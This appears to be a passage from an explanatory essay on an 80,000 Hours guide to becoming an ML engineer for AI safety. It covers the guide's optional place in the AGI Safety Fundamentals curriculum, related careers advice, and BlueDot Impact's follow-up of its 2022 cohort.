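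80,000 Hours kept OpenAI on its job board but listed only security and direct safety roles. It argued that a listing is an opportunity, not an endorsement of the employer, and that a talented person could still do important work there, such as protecting models from theft. Critics replied that readers would take a listing as an endorsement anyway. They have a point, because the guide describes the board as a list of "some of the most promising positions".

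Another defence is that the company will fill the job regardless, so it had better hire someone who cares about safety. Olsson told Wiblin, though, that being part of an organisation and caring in the abstract "is not an impact plan". The strength of the defence also depends on the job. Ziegler argued for taking his own role on the grounds that OpenAI had nobody else to fill it, which is a good reason to take a job in safety research but a bad reason to take one that speeds up dangerous systems. If hundreds of able people want an ordinary engineering job, a careful applicant who accepts it probably does little harm, but also makes little difference by caring about safety.

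The objection therefore applies most strongly to the guide's fallback of taking a non-safety job at an AI lab and transferring later. Olsson did think unrelated projects could be worthwhile for the experience or mentoring. The startups she recommended can provide both with less risk of speeding up the leading companies, but they don't give engineers the same chance to move internally to a safety team.

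## The guide as a reading in the AGI Safety Fundamentals course

AGI Safety Fundamentals is an online course about artificial general intelligence (AGI) and how to keep it doing what people want. AGI means AI that can do roughly the same range of mental work as people. EA Cambridge, an effective altruism group, started the course in 2021. BlueDot Impact, a non-profit that grew out of the group, was running it by the end of 2022.

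The AI researcher Richard Ngo wrote the *AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment curriculum*, which sets out eight weeks of readings, beginning with an optional introduction to machine learning. Each week, participants prepare for about two hours, then meet for an hour and a half in groups of four to six with a facilitator. After the readings, they have four weeks for a project of their own, which should take at least ten hours.

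A guide to becoming an ML engineer is a slightly odd fit for this course. Ngo says the curriculum doesn't aim to teach programming or practical machine learning, and he sends people who mainly want those skills elsewhere. The readings planned for the cohort that started in January 2022 didn't cover careers. Week 7, the last week of reading, covered only AI governance, meaning how governments, companies and other institutions should handle AI.

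The archived version that preceded the February 2023 course covers careers in week 7, alongside governance and agent foundations (the attempt to describe mathematically how an AI system reasons and acts in the world). The careers part is a single core reading, Ngo's *Careers in alignment* (2022). Ngo allowed 30 minutes for it, more than for any other core reading that week.

It isn't clear that any official cohort used this version. A new curriculum replaced it for the February 2023 course, and a participant's outline, *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)*, lists only a choice between governance and agent foundations for week 7. Many users of the archived version may have worked through it on their own, which Ngo encouraged.

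### Third of eleven

*Careers in alignment*, a core reading, opens with an excerpt from another careers document, by Adam Gleave. It then lists eleven "deeper dives", and participants read the two or three that seem most relevant to them. The guide, third on the list, was therefore optional reading.

Ngo put the readings for people with little programming or ML experience near the top and those for experienced researchers near the bottom. The guide comes after an introduction to coding and Andy Jones's appeal for engineers, and before an 80,000 Hours guide to AI policy, an essay by Neel Nanda on forming one's own views about AI safety, and a general careers guide by Charlie Rogers-Smith. The last five readings are mostly for researchers and include Gleave's advice on applying for PhDs, Andrej Karpathy's advice on surviving one, and Chris Olah's exercises for developing research taste.

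If participants had chosen at random, between 18% and 27% of them would have read the guide. In practice, a programmer new to machine learning would have been much more likely to pick it than someone halfway through a PhD. Ngo did little to promote the guide. He described Jones's post as covering the skills that large engineering companies working on safety look for, and wrote only "as above" next to the guide, even though most of it is about how to acquire those skills.

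Participants who kept to the 30 minutes had little time for the guide. The compilation takes seven minutes to listen to in BlueDot's audio version (2025) and ends with five to ten minutes of brainstorming about one's own career, which leaves 13 to 18 minutes for two or three readings. The guide fits because it takes less than ten minutes to read, but the interview with Olsson and Ziegler is many times longer. Most participants who chose the guide probably read the checklist but not the reasoning behind it.

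### The same advice from other people

The excerpt that Ngo expected everyone to read comes from Gleave's *Careers in Beneficial AI Research* (2020). Gleave, then a PhD student at Berkeley, divides technical AI research into the same four skills that Olsson had named on the podcast in 2018: software engineering, ML implementation, research direction and theory. Like her, he thinks job titles only roughly match these skills.

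Gleave thanks Rohin Shah, Dan Hendrycks and several anonymous reviewers, but he doesn't mention Olsson or link to the guide. He may have taken the division from the podcast, or both of them may have picked it up from colleagues. The dates don't show which is true. Gleave's document gives July 2020 as its last update, but it mentions Anthropic and Redwood Research, which were both founded in 2021, so some of the text must be later.

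Gleave is more cautious than 80,000 Hours about how quickly a programmer can switch. He thinks strong software engineers can typically learn ML implementation, but that it is "a very different style of development" and takes time to get used to. He calls Matthew Rahtz's experience representative, and for someone with a full-time job, Rahtz's eight months are probably a better estimate than Ziegler's six weeks. Rahtz still got into the field, since the excerpt in Ngo's compilation describes him as an engineer at DeepMind.

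In passages of his document that Ngo left out, Gleave says the best way to learn research engineering is to work somewhere with both excellent engineers and cutting-edge research. He recommends applying for residencies at industrial labs, which 80,000 Hours had mentioned only as a last option. He sees reproducing papers as a way to become a more attractive candidate. He also warns that a job building research infrastructure may do more harm than good at a company working towards AGI without a strong commitment to safety.

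In *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment*, Rogers-Smith (2022) says he "straight-up copied stuff" from seven people, including Olsson and Gleave. He puts Shah's and Gleave's names beside some of what he took from them. His advice on replicating papers has no name beside it, but it is very close to the 2018 guide's, including the suggestion to send a lab a specific plan first. He also lists the 2018 guide twice, once for help with replicating papers and once for careers. His own guide is sixth among Ngo's deeper dives, so participants who skipped the 2018 guide could still have picked up most of its advice.

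Rogers-Smith changed the exercises. He puts language models first and says he probably wouldn't start with reinforcement learning. One of his harder suggestions is to fine-tune a language model on human preferences, as Ziegler and colleagues did in 2019. Ziegler had got his job by copying other people's algorithms, four years before Rogers-Smith's guide came out.

### From reading to next steps

Ngo ends the compilation with a list of default next steps, and its advice on learning machine learning closely resembles the guide's. He recommends fast.ai's course by default and lists Google's crash course among the alternatives. He then suggests replicating papers and links to the list of key deep reinforcement learning papers that Ziegler used.

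But Ngo adds that people who have never implemented a neural network should start with supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples labeled with the right answers. This is sensible, because supervised learning is simpler. Ziegler had done a little supervised learning, but he told Wiblin and Harris that the deep reinforcement learning algorithms were "very nearly" his first serious machine learning project.

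Ngo's list is also broader than the guide. It includes research internships, PhD programmes with supervisors interested in alignment, and several sources of funding. He suggests that people start writing about alignment, for instance by reviewing papers informally, while 80,000 Hours had told beginners that they didn't need to focus on safety yet. Writing about alignment is more useful to someone who wants to choose research questions than to someone who wants to implement other people's ideas.

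Ngo says participants should prioritize learning skills when in doubt. He argues that machine learning and alignment are "unusually meritocratic", so skilled people can do very well without credentials. He may still be right about credentials, but the hiring managers MATS interviewed in late 2025 relied heavily on recommendations from colleagues they knew, which someone who has learned the skills alone at home won't have.

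The course projects gave participants a chance to try the guide's method. Ngo suggests that people with no ML experience train a neural network on a standard dataset. He suggests that those with a lot of experience replicate the paper Rahtz had struggled with, but in a simpler environment, such as the cart and pole. A standard project took 10 to 15 hours, less than a tenth of the guide's 200 hours, although Ngo was happy for people to attempt something bigger and present it unfinished.

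### What BlueDot offers now

BlueDot later used Rogers-Smith's guide. It published a version "with minor updates by Adam Jones" and recorded it as audio. It is unclear whether any current BlueDot course still assigns the 2018 guide, because the public page for its main technical course, *Technical AI Safety*, doesn't include a reading list.

That course is free and takes 30 hours over six days or six weeks, in groups of about eight. Careers now get more than a third of one week. *Completing the BlueDot Technical AI Safety Course*, an account by a participant with a software engineering background, lists how to start contributing as one of the course's six units. TAISI, a Toronto group that runs a near-copy of BlueDot's alignment curriculum, spends the last of its eight weeks on the same subject.

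BlueDot Impact also looks for promising participants during the course, introduces them to hiring managers and the heads of fellowships, and funds some of their projects. In 2018, 80,000 Hours could only advise readers to email a team's manager themselves. An introduction is probably much more useful, at least to the participants BlueDot selects.

### What became of the 2022 participants

In June 2024 BlueDot Impact published *2022 AI Alignment Course* (2024), a follow-up of the cohort that started in January 2022. BlueDot had received 450 applications and offered 342 places, at a cost of roughly £440 per student. From the application forms, it estimated that 18 of the 342 were already working on AI safety. It later searched for each person online, surveyed alumni in January 2024, and counted 123 who were working on AI safety more or less full-time. BlueDot gives this as 37%, but 123 out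 of 342 is 36%.

BlueDot claims only partial credit for the increase of 105. Of these people, 85 had said in their applications that they wanted to work on AI safety, and BlueDot claims only to have helped them find good roles sooner and do better in them. The other 20 had expressed no interest in such a career. BlueDot first says "most of the 20" would not be in the field without the course, but in its conclusion it counts all 20.

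Even the smaller claim is hard to check, because BlueDot had no comparison group. ChatGPT came out between the course and the survey, and interest in AI safety grew quickly, so some of these people might well have changed their plans anyway. BlueDot could have looked up the 108 applicants who didn't get an offer. They were presumably weaker candidates on average, so the comparison would have overstated the course's effect, but it would still have given some idea of how many people enter the field without it.

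The follow-up provides almost no information about the guide. BlueDot admits that in 2022 it "had no idea if people were doing the readings", let alone which optional ones they chose. The cohort may also have finished before *Careers in alignment* existed. The cohort was due to end in March 2022, but the compilation includes Rogers-Smith's guide, which mentions June 2022. Ngo could have given participants an earlier version, but the plan for that cohort didn't include careers.

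One reader also objected to the post's original title, which described the alumni as "having an impact", arguing that working on AI safety doesn't guarantee an impact and that there are many other ways to have one. The same reader liked the course overall but thought the post sounded too much like marketing to be easy to trust. BlueDot changed the title to "working on AI safety", which is closer to what it had measured.

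The 2022 cohort was probably unusual, too. At least 103 of the 342, or 30%, were already working on AI safety or hoping to when they applied. BlueDot now reports that it has trained more than 10,000 people since 2022 and that "100s" of them are working on making AI go well. If "100s" means fewer than a thousand, the share is below 10%, which suggests that much of the 36% was due to who applied in 2022. The lower share doesn't mean that the teaching has got worse, because many of those people finished recently and some probably took only an introductory course.
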